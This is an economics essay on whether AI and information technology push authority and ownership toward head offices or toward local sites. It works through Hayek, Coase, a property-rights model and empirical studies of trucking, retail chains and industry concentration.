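AI can give a clerk expertise, but it can also make her knowledge of her town available to head office. Once head office has that knowledge, it has less reason to leave decisions to her. Authority and ownership could then become more centralised even if clerks needed less help with their work.

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) makes the classic case for leaving decisions with people like the clerk. He was arguing against central planning of whole economies, but much of his reasoning applies inside a large firm. He accepted that a panel of experts might hold most scientific knowledge, but argued that nobody could gather everyone's knowledge of particular times and places. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty space on tramp steamers. Statistics can't convey this kind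 of knowledge, because statisticians have to group things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. An insurer's head office can't tell from the average cost of flood repairs in a region which local builders pad their invoices.

Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot", who can learn from prices what he needs to know about the rest of the economy. If tin becomes scarce, the people who use it need to know only that it costs more, not why it is scarce.

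The argument for making decisions locally depends on local knowledge being impossible to move. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) predict that if AI makes this knowledge movable, firms will become larger on average, industries will become more concentrated and local managers will have less autonomy.

### Why it matters who owns the café

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the property rights theory of the firm. Suppose a head office works with two café managers. Each manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify that effort. She and head office bargain over the proceeds afterwards, and whoever owns the café has a stronger position because they keep it if the bargaining fails. Nobody gets the full return on their effort, so everybody puts in too little. The best ownership arrangement is the one that gives people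 the strongest incentives.

Two numbers determine which arrangement that is. The gain from coordination, λ (lambda), is how many times more valuable a person's effort becomes when head office directs both cafés together instead of just one. Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the share, between 0 and 1, of her effort's value that a manager could get by running her café without head office.

The model divides the proceeds using the Shapley value, a standard rule that pays each party the average of what it adds on joining the business, across all the orders in which the three parties could join. A manager joins before head office in half of these orders, and then she can only work alone, because the two managers can't work together without head office. She joins after head office but before the other manager in one-sixth of the orders, and she joins last in one-third.

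Suppose some extra effort by a manager is worth £60 when she works with head office and only her own café is involved. If head office owns both cafés, she can do nothing alone, but whenever she joins head office it already has both cafés, so her effort is worth £60 × λ. That happens one time in six and adds 10λ pounds to her expected reward. If she owns her café, the same case adds only £10. But half the time she works alone and gets £60 × α, which adds another 30α pounds. Joining last is worth the same under either arrangement. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if 10λ is greater than 10 + 30α, or

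λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, central ownership adds more to her reward than local ownership only when λ is above 1.6. When λ is 2, central ownership adds £20 and local ownership adds £16. When λ is 1.5, central ownership adds only £15.

Head office has at least as much incentive to invest when it owns the cafés as when it doesn't, so if the condition holds, everyone makes more effort and the whole business is worth more. Even if λ is too low to meet the condition, central ownership can still be better if head office's own investments matter a great deal.

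None of this holds if the manager's knowledge can't be turned into data. Head office could own both cafés, but each would be useless without the manager who understood it. When head office bargained with one manager, the other café would add nothing, and λ would drop out of the calculation. The £60 of effort would then add £10 to the manager's reward under central ownership and £16 under local ownership, however large the gains from coordination. Head office's incentives would be the same under both, so the managers should own the cafés, which is Hayek's conclusion expressed in terms of ownership.

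AI changes the result by turning local knowledge into data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that it can read old records, learn working methods from transcripts of experts at work, and find patterns that no person had noticed. A shopkeeper might once have been the only person who knew that a customer regularly bought peppermint ice cream, but till records can now show this to head office. Software that compared invoices from all of an insurer's offices might spot dishonest builders better than a clerk who sees only one town.

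Once the knowledge can move, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again, so codification alone doesn't make central ownership better. For example, a group of restaurants with different menus and suppliers might have a λ of 1.1, and the condition would then give no reason to centralise them.

### How many sites head office can handle

Hayek also doubted that any single mind could process all the relevant knowledge, even if somebody delivered it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent this limit by supposing that head office can process information from only K of its N sites. If the sites are alike, central ownership is better whenever

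λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With two sites and no limit on attention, this is the same as the earlier condition. For a chain of 100 sites with α = 0.2, the second bracket equals 1.204, and the required gain from coordination depends on how many sites head office can process.

| Sites that head office can process (K) | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 6.02 |
| 50 | 2.41 |
| 80 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 1.20 |

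Few businesses could make local effort six times as valuable by coordinating it. A 20% gain is much more plausible, for instance in a chain that moves stock between its shops. So if AI let head office keep track of all 100 sites instead of 20, central ownership could go from implausible to attractive without any change in how much the sites depended on one another.

The model probably exaggerates the effect of limited attention. It assumes that when head office owns a site but can't process it, the site's manager gets nothing from the cases in which she works with head office alone. It also compares only owning every site with owning none, whereas a real chain could run 20 sites itself and franchise the other 80. Finally, it uses the same λ for two sites as for 100, but in practice λ would probably depend on how many sites head office coordinated.

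AI has increased the amount of information that one decision-maker can use. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that by 2025 some models could take in several hundred to a couple of thousand pages at once, and could search databases for more. The effect on K is harder to judge, because reading a site's records is only part of deciding what the site should do. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate K, λ or α for any actual firm.

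The model predicts firm size, measured as the number of sites under one owner. If a chain buys 100 independent cafés with ten workers each, it gains 1,000 employees and all the cafés' sales, even though no café has hired anyone or sold more. AI could also reduce the number of workers in each café, so employees per site might fall while employees per firm rise.

### Cookies and supermarkets

Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to run its shops in the 1980s. The system forecast each store's customers and gave staff instructions on when to mix dough, what to bake, when to call in extra help and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said in a 1987 interview that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." The Los Angeles Times' *Mrs. Fields Shares a Recipe* reported that the company owned all 350 of its stores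 and that Fields credited a lean management structure and the computer system.

Mrs. Fields is a clear example of software taking authority away from store managers, but it is poor evidence that centralisation helped the company. The company expanded too fast and borrowed heavily. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Creditors Put Bite on Mrs. Fields Cookies* (1993), it lost $87.2 million in 1991, and its lenders later took nearly 80% of the company in exchange for writing off $46 million of debt. By then about 380 of its roughly 780 stores were franchises or licensed outlets. The company blamed falling sales in shopping malls, and nothing suggests that the software caused the trouble.

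The business magazine SUCCESS (1993) reported that Mrs. Fields was handing 250 more of its own stores to franchisees while keeping the software, which continued to project how many cookies each store should prepare in the next hour. The baking plan therefore still came from headquarters even as ownership moved to franchisees.

One franchisee in California sent sample trays to local businesses, and a bank responded with a $1,000 order. He said an owner would do that kind of marketing but an employee wouldn't. In the model's terms, the software had codified the baking but not the search for customers, and ownership still gave people a reason to search. The company said sales had risen 17% in franchised stores using the system. That figure doesn't separate the effect of the software from the effect of new owners, and companies that sell franchises have an interest in reporting sales growth.

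Walmart centralised on a much larger scale. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how, from 1987, a private satellite network gave its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, a live view of sales in every store. In 1991 the company added Retail Link, which generated each store's orders automatically and shared sales data with suppliers. Category managers at headquarters, rather than store managers, decided which items each store would stock and in what quantities. Walmart already owned its stores, so the change shifted authority over stock rather than ownership.

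Both cases show that a firm can run many sites from the centre once it has the data, but not how much the data contributed to either firm's growth, because nobody knows how either would have done without it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite rising industry concentration, but that has several possible causes.

### Computers in trucks

American trucking provides better evidence of cause and effect. Some long-distance drivers own their trucks and work as contractors, while others drive company trucks. Owners have good reason to treat the engine gently, since they pay for the wear. But when a truck is far from home and the dispatcher finds a load for the return journey, an owner can haggle or turn it down, whereas a company driver has to take it.

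On-board computers weakened the case for drivers owning their trucks, because a company could now check how drivers treated the trucks it owned. The simplest kind, a trip recorder, cost about $500 and logged speed, acceleration and fuel use. More advanced systems also sent the truck's location to the dispatcher and carried short messages.

In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), Baker and Hubbard measured how on-board computers affected whether drivers owned their trucks. They used US Census surveys of 19,308 trucks in 1987, when hardly any had the computers, and 35,204 in 1992. Over that period, the share of trucks driven by their owners fell from 14.6% to 10.1%. The surveys sampled different trucks each time, so the researchers grouped them into narrow segments, such as California-based trucks that carried food long distances in refrigerated vans. Driver ownership fell most in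 the segments where the computers spread most, and the link was strongest for long journeys, where drivers have the most freedom to speed and then rest.

Baker and Hubbard conclude that the computers account for a quarter to a half of the fall, or roughly one to two percentage points. The higher figure comes from a test based on cargo. Companies that carry petroleum or chemicals, for instance, have extra reasons to install computers, such as proving to insurers that their trucks are driven safely. The test assumes that cargo type had no other influence on changes in ownership during those years. That seems reasonable, though nobody can check it directly.

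The result is less solid than the headline range suggests. The main estimates use only the 426 segments that had both kinds of driver in both years. In a simple analysis of all 3,676 segments in percentage points, the overall effect was small and could have been chance. The researchers note that nearly half of those segments had no owner-drivers to begin with, so ownership there couldn't fall. They also found a clear effect using a different method that included all the segments. On short journeys, the link ran the other way, which they attribute to a bias from grouping the trucks.

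Fuel records provide some evidence that company drivers drove more carefully when somebody could check. On long journeys, company trucks with trip recorders went 0.29 miles further per gallon than company trucks without any computer. For owner-drivers the difference was only 0.13 miles. Better maintenance should have helped both groups, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. However, the gap is only marginally significant, and it did not appear with the advanced systems.

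In this case, better data led to larger firms, measured by the trucks they owned and the drivers they employed. The study therefore supports the general idea that information affects ownership. It doesn't test whether a firm that codifies local knowledge will bring the people who had it in-house, because the companies' data covered how drivers behaved rather than what they knew.

Baker and Hubbard (2003), in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, found that the same computers could also make firms less integrated, by leading manufacturers and retailers to hire trucking companies instead of carrying goods in their own trucks. They used surveys from 1987, 1992 and 1997 to separate the value of monitoring drivers from the value of knowing where trucks were.

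Monitoring with trip recorders moved work into firms' own fleets, where drivers often unload and sort cargo as well as drive. Without a record, it is hard to tell how they divide their time. Where trip recorders spread to an extra 20% of trucks in a segment, about two percentage points more of its work moved in-house. Systems with location data and messaging moved work to trucking companies instead, because they help most when a dispatcher can fill a truck with loads from many customers, as a trucking company can. If 20% of trucks had these systems instead of trip recorders, about three percentage points more of the work went to trucking companies. A further test of causation did not clearly separate the two effects.

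Asked whether information technology had led to larger or smaller firms in trucking, Baker and Hubbard answer "Yes". They connect the second effect to Hayek: if markets are good at using scattered information, technology that makes coordination easier may help markets more than it helps firms. This is awkward for Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, in which greater gains from coordination always favour central ownership. The managers in that model can coordinate only through head office, whereas a manufacturer with a load to move can call a trucking company. (The trucks still belonged to somebody, of course, so trucking companies may have grown as their customers' fleets shrank.)

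### What could keep decisions local

A central system that learns from past data has difficulty with rare situations. A model trained on thousands of burst pipes may be no help with the first claim from a new kind of heating system, while a clerk can go and look at it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this but expect the clerk's advantage to shrink as AI collects more data and gets better at learning from a few examples. That reply would probably not have satisfied Hayek, who thought that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change", because old data cover new circumstances worst. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also allow that local decisions may work better in turbulent periods. Most plausibly, head office will take the routine decisions and leave the unusual ones to people on the spot, at least for a while.

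Delay is a reason to make decisions locally in fewer cases. A rover on Mars has to act on its own because a signal from Earth takes about 4 to 21 minutes to reach it, and some financial trading and military drones can't wait even milliseconds, but an insurance claim can wait for an answer from headquarters. And when a machine makes the local decision, as when a truck brakes by itself, the driver gains no authority.

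The effect on local incentives is a more serious problem. In the model, central ownership can strengthen a manager's incentives because she shares in the gains from coordination. She can bargain for that share only if what she has learned is worth less without her. If software records her methods as she works, head office keeps them when she leaves, and she has little to bargain with. She might then stop trying to learn more, and the data would gradually become outdated. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention that centralisation may weaken incentives to acquire skills, but the conditions on λ leave this effect out. Firms could respond by paying people for useful discoveries or by selling them their stores, as Mrs. Fields did.

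Law can also keep decisions local or divide them among firms. Professional licences require a qualified person to make certain decisions, privacy rules can stop a company from pooling its data, and competition authorities can block mergers. Merger control limits ownership, while a rule that a doctor must approve a treatment protects the doctor's authority, though perhaps only formally if her employer expects her to accept whatever the software recommends. Governments may also have political reasons to keep such limits. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (2021) warns that centralised information can lead to corruption or even totalitarianism.

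Knowledge can also move from headquarters to local businesses. *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb's published reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, points out that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge is at headquarters, where staff understand marketing and supply chains, while the local outlet follows a manual. If AI made that expertise available to everyone, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Online platforms such as Shopify already give small sellers tools for payments and logistics that only large companies used to have.

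Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards, but they expect central ownership to prevail wherever sites depend heavily on one another. The two positions are compatible. Goldfarb's prediction seems more likely for independent restaurants, which gain little from coordinating with others, than for supermarket chains, which gain a lot from coordinating their shared warehouses and suppliers. AI can also spread general expertise more easily than private data. A café owner can ask an AI system how to forecast demand, but only a chain has the sales records of 100 other cafés. Platforms are an intermediate case, because sellers own their businesses and choose their products but depend on the platform's terms.

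### Why the hierarchy models point the other way

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* predicts that advanced autonomous AI makes firms more decentralised, which seems to be the opposite of what Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict. Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "decentralised". The hierarchy models are about who solves a problem without help, while Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model is about who owns the assets and has the authority that comes with them. Several of the cases above show how one can be decentralised without the other.

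| | Who works out what to do | Who has authority | Who owns the main asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs. Fields store run by the company | Head office's software | Head office | The company |
| Mrs. Fields store run by a franchisee | Software plans the baking; the franchisee finds customers | Shared under the franchise contract | The franchisee |
| Truck driven by its owner | The dispatcher finds loads; the driver handles the road | The driver can refuse a load | The driver |
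| Company truck with a trip recorder | The same as for an owner-driver | The company assigns loads | The company |

When a trucking company replaced owner-drivers with employees, it gained authority as well as ownership of the trucks, but drivers still dealt with whatever happened on the road. Authority and problem-solving also sat at different levels in the earlier claims office example, where AI advice let clerks solve more problems themselves but management cut their approval limit.

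The theories also concern different kinds of knowledge. The theory of knowledge hierarchies deals with general expertise that is equally useful in every town, such as how to interpret a difficult policy. Hayek wrote about local facts, such as which builder to distrust. AI can bring expertise to the clerk and local facts to head office at the same time.

A knowledge hierarchy, in which staff pass up the problems they can't solve, makes sense only while nobody can tell in advance which problems are hard. If a firm codified enough local knowledge to predict that, head office would choose which claims its clerks saw, and the share they settled without help would depend on that choice as well as on their knowledge. At Mrs. Fields, the software went further and worked out the answer before store staff asked a question.

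The predictions about firm size conflict less than they seem to, because the "firms" in the hierarchy models are really teams, while a firm in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model is everything under one owner. Basic AI could therefore reduce the output of the largest teams while codified knowledge led a single company to own many more teams.

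## Why computers were linked first to smaller firms and later to larger ones

On-board computers made some trucking fleets larger and others smaller. Studies of the wider American economy have found the same two effects, though mostly in different periods. A study published in 1994 linked investment in information technology to smaller firms. A later study, which used data from 2004 to 2013, linked it to larger firms, and the link was much clearer when size was measured by sales rather than by number of employees.

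Two mechanisms can explain these results. Computers make it cheaper to deal with suppliers, so firms can buy things they used to make, which lowers their employment and value added. Computers also let a firm copy a good way of working to all its sites, which increases the sales of the best firms and sometimes their employment. AI could strengthen both mechanisms.

### When buying becomes cheaper than making

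Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that firms exist, even though markets can coordinate production through prices, because using markets is costly. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each purchase. A firm avoids many of these contracts because an employee agrees once to follow the employer's instructions, within limits.

Organising work inside a firm also has a cost, which Coase expected to rise as the firm took on more varied work in more places and its managers made more mistakes. A firm should therefore grow until doing one more task itself costs as much as buying it from someone else. "Size" here means the number of transactions the firm organises. An insurer that replaces its own loss adjusters with outside ones organises fewer transactions, as well as employing fewer people.

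Coase saw that technology could move this boundary either way. He wrote that the telephone would tend to make firms larger because it reduced the cost of organising distant work. But he added in a footnote that most inventions also change the cost of using markets. If the telephone reduced that cost more than the cost of organising work within the firm, firms would become smaller.

Malone, Yates and Benjamin (1986), in *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies*, made a more definite prediction that information technology would move work from firms to markets. They divided the cost of anything a firm needs into production and coordination costs. Outside suppliers usually produce more cheaply because they share staff and equipment among many customers, but coordinating with them costs more because the buyer has to compare suppliers and guard against dishonest ones. If computers reduce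 coordination costs everywhere, outside suppliers keep their production advantage while their coordination disadvantage shrinks.

Suppose an insurer needs a loss adjuster to inspect a damaged house, and faces these costs:

| | Own adjuster | Outside adjuster |
|---|---|---|
| Production | £100 | £80 |
| Coordination | £10 | £40 |
| Total at the start | £110 | £120 |
| Total if both coordination costs halve | £105 | £100 |
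| Total if both coordination costs fall by £5 | £105 | £115 |
| Total if coordination costs fall 90% inside and 20% outside | £101 | £112 |

At first, it is cheaper for the insurer to employ its own adjusters. If coordination costs inside and outside the firm fall by the same percentage, outside adjusters become cheaper once that fall exceeds a third. But the insurer would keep employing its own adjusters if both costs fell by £5, or if the software mainly helped it schedule its own staff. The prediction therefore depends on which costs computers reduce.

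Malone and his co-authors' main example was airline bookings. As computerised reservation systems spread, the share of bookings made through travel agents rather than airlines' own sales departments doubled from 35% to 70%. Flights suit the theory because they are easy to describe and the same for every buyer. Malone and his co-authors expected firms to keep work on complicated products designed for one customer in-house, or to rely on a single close supplier. Greater use of markets doesn't make every firm smaller, however. United and American, which owned the two reservation systems, gained a new business charging other airlines to appear in them.

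Whether cheaper contracting reduces average firm size depends partly on who the suppliers are. *Beyond Computation* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000) describes a system that let hospitals order supplies electronically from Baxter, a large medical supplier. Baxter's sales staff used to write out each order by hand, which cost $25 to $35 per order, and a large hospital could generate 50,000 orders a year. Once orders were electronic, Baxter also took over tasks that hospitals had done themselves, such as designing stockrooms and deciding when to refill them, so work moved from the hospitals to a company that was already large.

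General Motors, which had made many of its own parts, did create a new firm when it outsourced. In 1999 it turned one of its parts divisions, Delphi, into a separate company with $28 billion in sales.

### Early evidence of smaller firms

Average employment per American firm had been falling, and in *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994), Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues tested whether computers were partly responsible. They compared industries' investment in information technology with four measures of firm size, including employees per firm and sales per firm. They found that average firm size fell after an industry invested more, and the fall was largest two to three years later.

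Looking at sales as well as employees was important because computers that only replaced workers would reduce employees per firm but not sales per firm, whereas outsourcing can reduce both. Suppose a carmaker with sales of £100 million spins off a division that makes £40 million worth of parts for it. The carmaker still sells £100 million worth of cars, but average sales across the two firms are £70 million.

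The delay fits the theory too, since firms need time to find suppliers and reorganise. It also makes it less likely that a fall in firm size caused the investment. But something else, such as foreign competition, might have pushed manufacturers to buy computers and later to close plants.

Lorin Hitt tested the mechanism more directly in 1999, using data on individual firms. He found, as Brynjolfsson and Hitt report, that firms with more information technology were less vertically integrated, meaning they carried out fewer stages of production themselves. This is better evidence for the theory than a fall in average size, because it measures what firms make themselves and what they buy. By 2000, most research on the question had linked computers to smaller and less integrated firms.

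### Copying a good process to every site

The pharmacy chain CVS found in 2002 that 17% of its prescriptions ran into problems when its computers checked the customer's insurance. The check ran about an hour before the customer was due to collect the medicine, and staff couldn't solve most of the problems without the customer. A team moved the check to when the customer handed in the prescription. CVS controlled the steps through software, so it could make the same change in more than 4,000 pharmacies within a year.

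*Scale without Mass* (Brynjolfsson, McAfee and colleagues, 2007) uses this case to show why such software favours large firms. Working out a better process costs about the same for one pharmacy as for 4,000. If CVS had spent $4 million on it, it would have paid $1,000 per pharmacy, while the owner of a single pharmacy would have had to pay the full $4 million.

Their model has two chains with a branch in each of many cities, where every customer goes to the cheaper branch. Some branches work better than others, and software brings the rest closer to the standard of the best. In a slightly simplified version, suppose that chain A's best branch can serve a customer for £1 less than chain B's best branch. The chains copy imperfectly, so in any given city A's advantage could be up to k pounds more or less than £1, with every value in that range equally likely. When k is at least 1, A is cheaper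 in a share of cities equal to

(k + 1) / 2k

If k is £10, A wins 55% of the market. If better software cuts k to £2, A wins 75%, and if k is £1 or less, A wins the whole market. The market becomes much more concentrated even though A's best branch is no better than before.

The same software makes market leaders easier to overtake, because a rival that finds a better process can also spread it quickly through its own business. In January 1998, the brokerage Charles Schwab offered all its customers online share trades for $29.95 each, and by December it was worth more on the stock market than the much larger Merrill Lynch. Merrill Lynch then introduced its own online service, and by October 2005 it was worth almost four times as much as Schwab. An industry can therefore become more concentrated even as its leading firms change.

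The argument also depends on firms finding it harder to copy one another's practices than to replicate their own. By one estimate, at least 80% of the cost of a large business software project goes on the firm's own practices and training. A competitor can buy the same software but still has to do most of that work itself. Kmart announced a $1.7 billion programme in 2000 to adopt many of Walmart's methods and went bankrupt in January 2002, but this is weaker evidence because Kmart had plenty of other problems.

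Copying a process doesn't have to centralise authority. The clothing company Zara gave the managers of more than 750 shops the same ordering software and deadlines, but let each manager use their knowledge of local taste to decide what to order.

*Scale without Mass* tested the theory on 61 American industries from 1987 to 2004. It measured concentration by adding up the squares of public companies' shares of their industry's sales. Over the whole period, concentration did not grow faster in industries that relied heavily on information technology. After 1996 it did, which reversed the earlier pattern. The researchers picked 1996 partly because the change was sharpest then, but 1995 and 1997 gave very similar results.

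### Larger firms in Census data

The most detailed evidence that computers make firms larger comes from confidential US Census records on about 5,000 firms. *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, 2023) uses these records to compare firms' spending on information technology with their sales and employment. In the revised version of its model, technology lets a firm copy the routines of its most efficient establishment to other places. Each extra unit then costs less to produce, so the firm sells more, but its employment could rise or fall. For example, if it produces 25% more but needs 20% fewer workers for each unit, its employment stays the same.

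In a summary of the original version, Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang reported that every extra $60 of spending on information technology per worker was associated with $1 million more revenue and two more employees per firm. The association with revenue was clear only among larger firms. Firms that spent more also operated in more places and industries. A 1% rise in spending per worker was associated with 0.03% more establishments and a 0.1% fall in the labour share, the share of a firm's revenue that goes to its workers.

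The study's original abstract linked information technology to increases in both employment and sales, but the revised abstract describes the effects on employment as "smaller and more ambiguous". The study therefore supports scale without mass, in which sales grow faster than employment, better than it supports the claim that computers lead firms to employ more people.

The correlation with sales probably overstates the technology's effect. In a firm with 1,000 workers, $60 per worker is only $60,000, which alone would be unlikely to bring in $1 million of sales. Well-run firms may both grow faster and spend more on computers.

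The researchers tried to deal with this problem by comparing changes over periods of up to five years, and by using the share of an industry's workers in sedentary jobs to predict its spending on information technology. People who sit at work are more likely to use computers, so industries with many such workers tended to adopt new systems earlier and more intensively. Both tests suggested that the technology had caused some of the growth, especially in sales.

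The test based on sedentary work assumes that such work affects firm size only through information technology, which is hard to accept completely. Banks and consultancies differ from restaurants and builders in many other ways. For instance, their services are easier to sell at a distance, which could have helped the largest firms expand whether or not they used more information technology. Because the measure varies only between industries, it also can't explain why one firm outgrew its direct competitors. A causal effect of information technology on sales is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

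### Industries, countries and a century of concentration

*Information Technology & Industry Concentration* (Bessen, 2017) focused on proprietary systems, which firms develop for their own use and competitors can't buy. Industries that used more of them were more concentrated, and their concentration rose faster. They also had larger plants, and their top four firms had a greater lead over the rest in productivity and profit margins. The 2020 journal version attributes most of the growth in concentration to proprietary software, on which American firms were spending about $250 billion a year. The Census study borrowed Bessen's test based on sedentary work, so the two studies could share the same error.

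Copying across sites should make firms grow by adding sites rather than by enlarging each one. In *The Industrial Revolution in Services*, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg found this pattern in American services, retail and wholesale between 1977 and 2013. National concentration rose because firms expanded into more local markets, while employment per establishment fell. They argue that new technologies let firms pay a fixed cost once to lower their costs everywhere. Their data fit that explanation, but other advantages of a national chain, such as its brand, could produce a similar pattern.

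They also found that the top firms' share of all American employment stayed roughly stable, because these firms had come to specialise in the industries where concentration was rising. For example, a few chains can take over the pharmacy business without the largest companies in the economy employing a greater share of all workers.

In *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, Danial Lashkari, Arthur Bauer and Jocelyn Boussard found in French data that larger firms use more information technology relative to their other inputs, which may be another reason why cheaper computers favour large firms. Suppose a large firm spends 10% of its budget on computing and a small one spends 2%. If the price of computing halves, the large firm's costs fall by 5% and the small firm's by 1%.

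But concentration was rising long before computers. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, by Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann, found that the largest 1% of American corporations held about 70% of corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97% in the 2010s. The increase was stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. Computers therefore can't have started the trend, although they may have helped it spread to services. The trend fits the more general idea that any technology with a high fixed cost and a low cost per unit favours large producers.

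### Why the findings changed

The studies that seem to disagree measured different things in different periods.

| | Period | What they compared | What went with more information technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* | Published in 1994 | Industries | Smaller firms on average |
| Hitt | Published in 1999 | Firms | Fewer stages of production in-house |
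| *Scale without Mass* | 1987 to 2004 | Industries | Faster growth in concentration, but only after 1996 |
| Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues | 2004 to 2013 | Firms | More sales and, less clearly, more employees |

One possible reason for the reversal is that the technology changed. Early systems such as electronic ordering made it cheaper to deal with suppliers. From the mid-1990s, many large companies bought software such as SAP's R/3, released in 1992, to run their own operations, and the internet made it easier to extend this software to distant sites.

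The best evidence for this explanation is that the link between investment in information technology and concentration reversed within a single set of data in *Scale without Mass*, so a switch from studying industries to studying firms can't account for it. But the internet made it easier to find suppliers in the same years, and the study measured total investment in information technology, not what firms used it for. The number of American public companies also began a long decline at about that time. The researchers adjusted for the number of firms, but mergers and delistings could still have affected which firms led each industry.

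Firm-level and industry-level data can also give opposite results, because computers can enlarge the firms that use them while reducing average firm size. Imagine an industry of ten firms with 100 employees each. One installs new software and grows to 150 employees, the other nine shrink to 95 each, and five new firms enter with ten employees each. Firm-level data would link the software to 50% growth, while industry-level data would link it to a fall in average firm size from 100 employees to about 70. The largest firm's share of employment would also rise, from 10% to 14%.

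Outsourcing can produce a similar disagreement. If a retailer uses computers to open more shops and to hand its deliveries to a contractor, its sales rise while its employment may not change. This would help explain why the Census study found a stronger effect on sales than on employment, although copying a labour-saving process would also raise sales more than employment. The published figures can't show how much each contributed.

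The results also depend on which industries a study covers. In slides on the revised Census study from July 2025, Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues show that average firm size fell in manufacturing but grew in wholesale, retail and services. Between 1977 and 2013, the share of employment in the top 10% of firms rose by about 23% in retail, 19% in wholesale and 8% in services (relative increases, not percentage points). A factory can buy parts from other firms, while a retail chain can copy a process across many similar shops, so computers may well have affected them differently even in the same year.

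A change in technology probably explains part of the reversal, but nobody has shown how much. To find out, researchers would need to know whether each firm's software linked it to suppliers or standardised its own sites, and then track what the firm bought and sold. The trucking study came close by distinguishing trip recorders from systems with location data, and it found both effects in the same industry at the same time.

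### How AI agents could change what firms buy

AI agents could make it much cheaper to find and use suppliers. In 1986, Malone, Yates and Benjamin imagined "automated buyers' agents" that would compare flights by cost, arrival time and seat. So far, most research on how agents affect the boundary of the firm offers arguments and models rather than measurements.

*Going Headless?* (2026) applies Coase's reasoning to companies that sell complete AI systems for one field, such as law or accounting. A law firm that wants AI can develop its own, buy a complete system, or combine parts from several suppliers. Combining parts used to require making different data formats work together and fixing errors between the parts, which usually cost more than the complete system. If an agent can do that work cheaply, customers will pay less for the parts it can easily combine but still pay for the ones it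 can't. Companies that sell complete systems would then have less to sell.

*The Headless Firm* generalises this argument with a model of coordination costs. If every supplier's system has to connect directly to every other, 10 suppliers need 45 connections and 100 need 4,950. If each system connects to one shared standard instead, 100 suppliers need only 100 connections. A shared standard could therefore let a firm use many small specialist suppliers without an unmanageable amount of work to connect them.

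The firm still has to check what the suppliers produce. In the model, the cost of checking a task that involves k suppliers is

b × k^γ + d × q × k²

The first part is the cost of checking each supplier's work separately. It grows slowly if γ (gamma) is below 1, meaning the firm can reuse the same tests. The second part is the cost of checking that the suppliers' work is consistent. Here q is the fraction of suppliers whose work has to agree. The constants b and d set how expensive each kind of checking is.

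Suppose b and d are 1 and γ is one half. If no supplier's work has to agree with another's, going from 4 suppliers to 16 only doubles the cost of checking, from 2 to 4. If a tenth of the work does (q = 0.1), the cost rises about eightfold, from 3.6 to 29.6. Small specialists should therefore do best in work such as research and drafting, where a customer can judge each piece separately. A bank's ledger, in which every entry has to match the others, would probably stay under one firm's control.

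The model can be tested because it predicts that the cost of adding another supplier will stay about the same however many a firm already has. *The Headless Firm* supports this only with anecdotes, such as how quickly developers can connect new tools through a shared standard. Its authors founded a company that builds systems of this kind, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

A firm that outsources work may also be unable to hand over responsibility for it. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that somebody has to defend a decision that AI helped to make, and that another organisation may hold the evidence needed to do so. An insurer could pay another company's agents to assess its claims, but it would still have to explain to a customer or a regulator why it had refused one. It might therefore keep its own reviewers and records, and shrink by less than the cost of the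 assessments alone would suggest. It could also keep authority over difficult claims, even if outside agents solved most of the problems.

AI can also make it cheaper for firms to do things themselves. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) considers AI that writes software. Earlier research broadly supports the idea that firms develop their own software when their needs are unusual and buy it when their needs are common. If AI reduces the cost of writing software, firms could find it worthwhile to develop even fairly ordinary programs in-house. A firm that did so would buy less software, and its value added would rise. It would be larger by Coase's measure but might have no more employees.

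### Rented models and private data

Larger firms gain more from copying a process because they can spread its fixed cost over more sales, but renting AI removes part of that cost. Suppose it costs £1 million a year to develop and maintain software that assesses insurance claims. An insurer with a million claims a year pays £1 for each, while one with 10,000 pays £100. If both can instead rent an equally good AI system for £2 a claim, the small insurer's cost per claim falls almost to the large insurer's £1.

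*The Headless Firm* makes a related point about companies that sell software. An extra customer for an ordinary program costs the seller almost nothing, but AI uses computing power for every task, so a large seller can't spread the cost of that power over more customers.

Each insurer would still have to connect the AI to its records and train staff to use it. If that cost £200,000 a year, the total would be £2.20 per claim for the large insurer and £22 for the small one. In the earlier business software projects, the firm's own practices and training made up most of the cost. If the same is true of AI, small firms would still have higher unit costs than large ones, even with equal access to the best models. Agents that could connect themselves to a firm's records would help small firms more.

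Private data could give large firms another advantage. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a feedback loop in which a firm's agents produce data as they work, the firm uses the data to improve them, and the better agents bring in more business. A firm can copy each improvement to all of its agents at once, which it can't do with what one employee has learned. An insurer that settled a million claims a year would improve its agents faster than one that settled 10,000.

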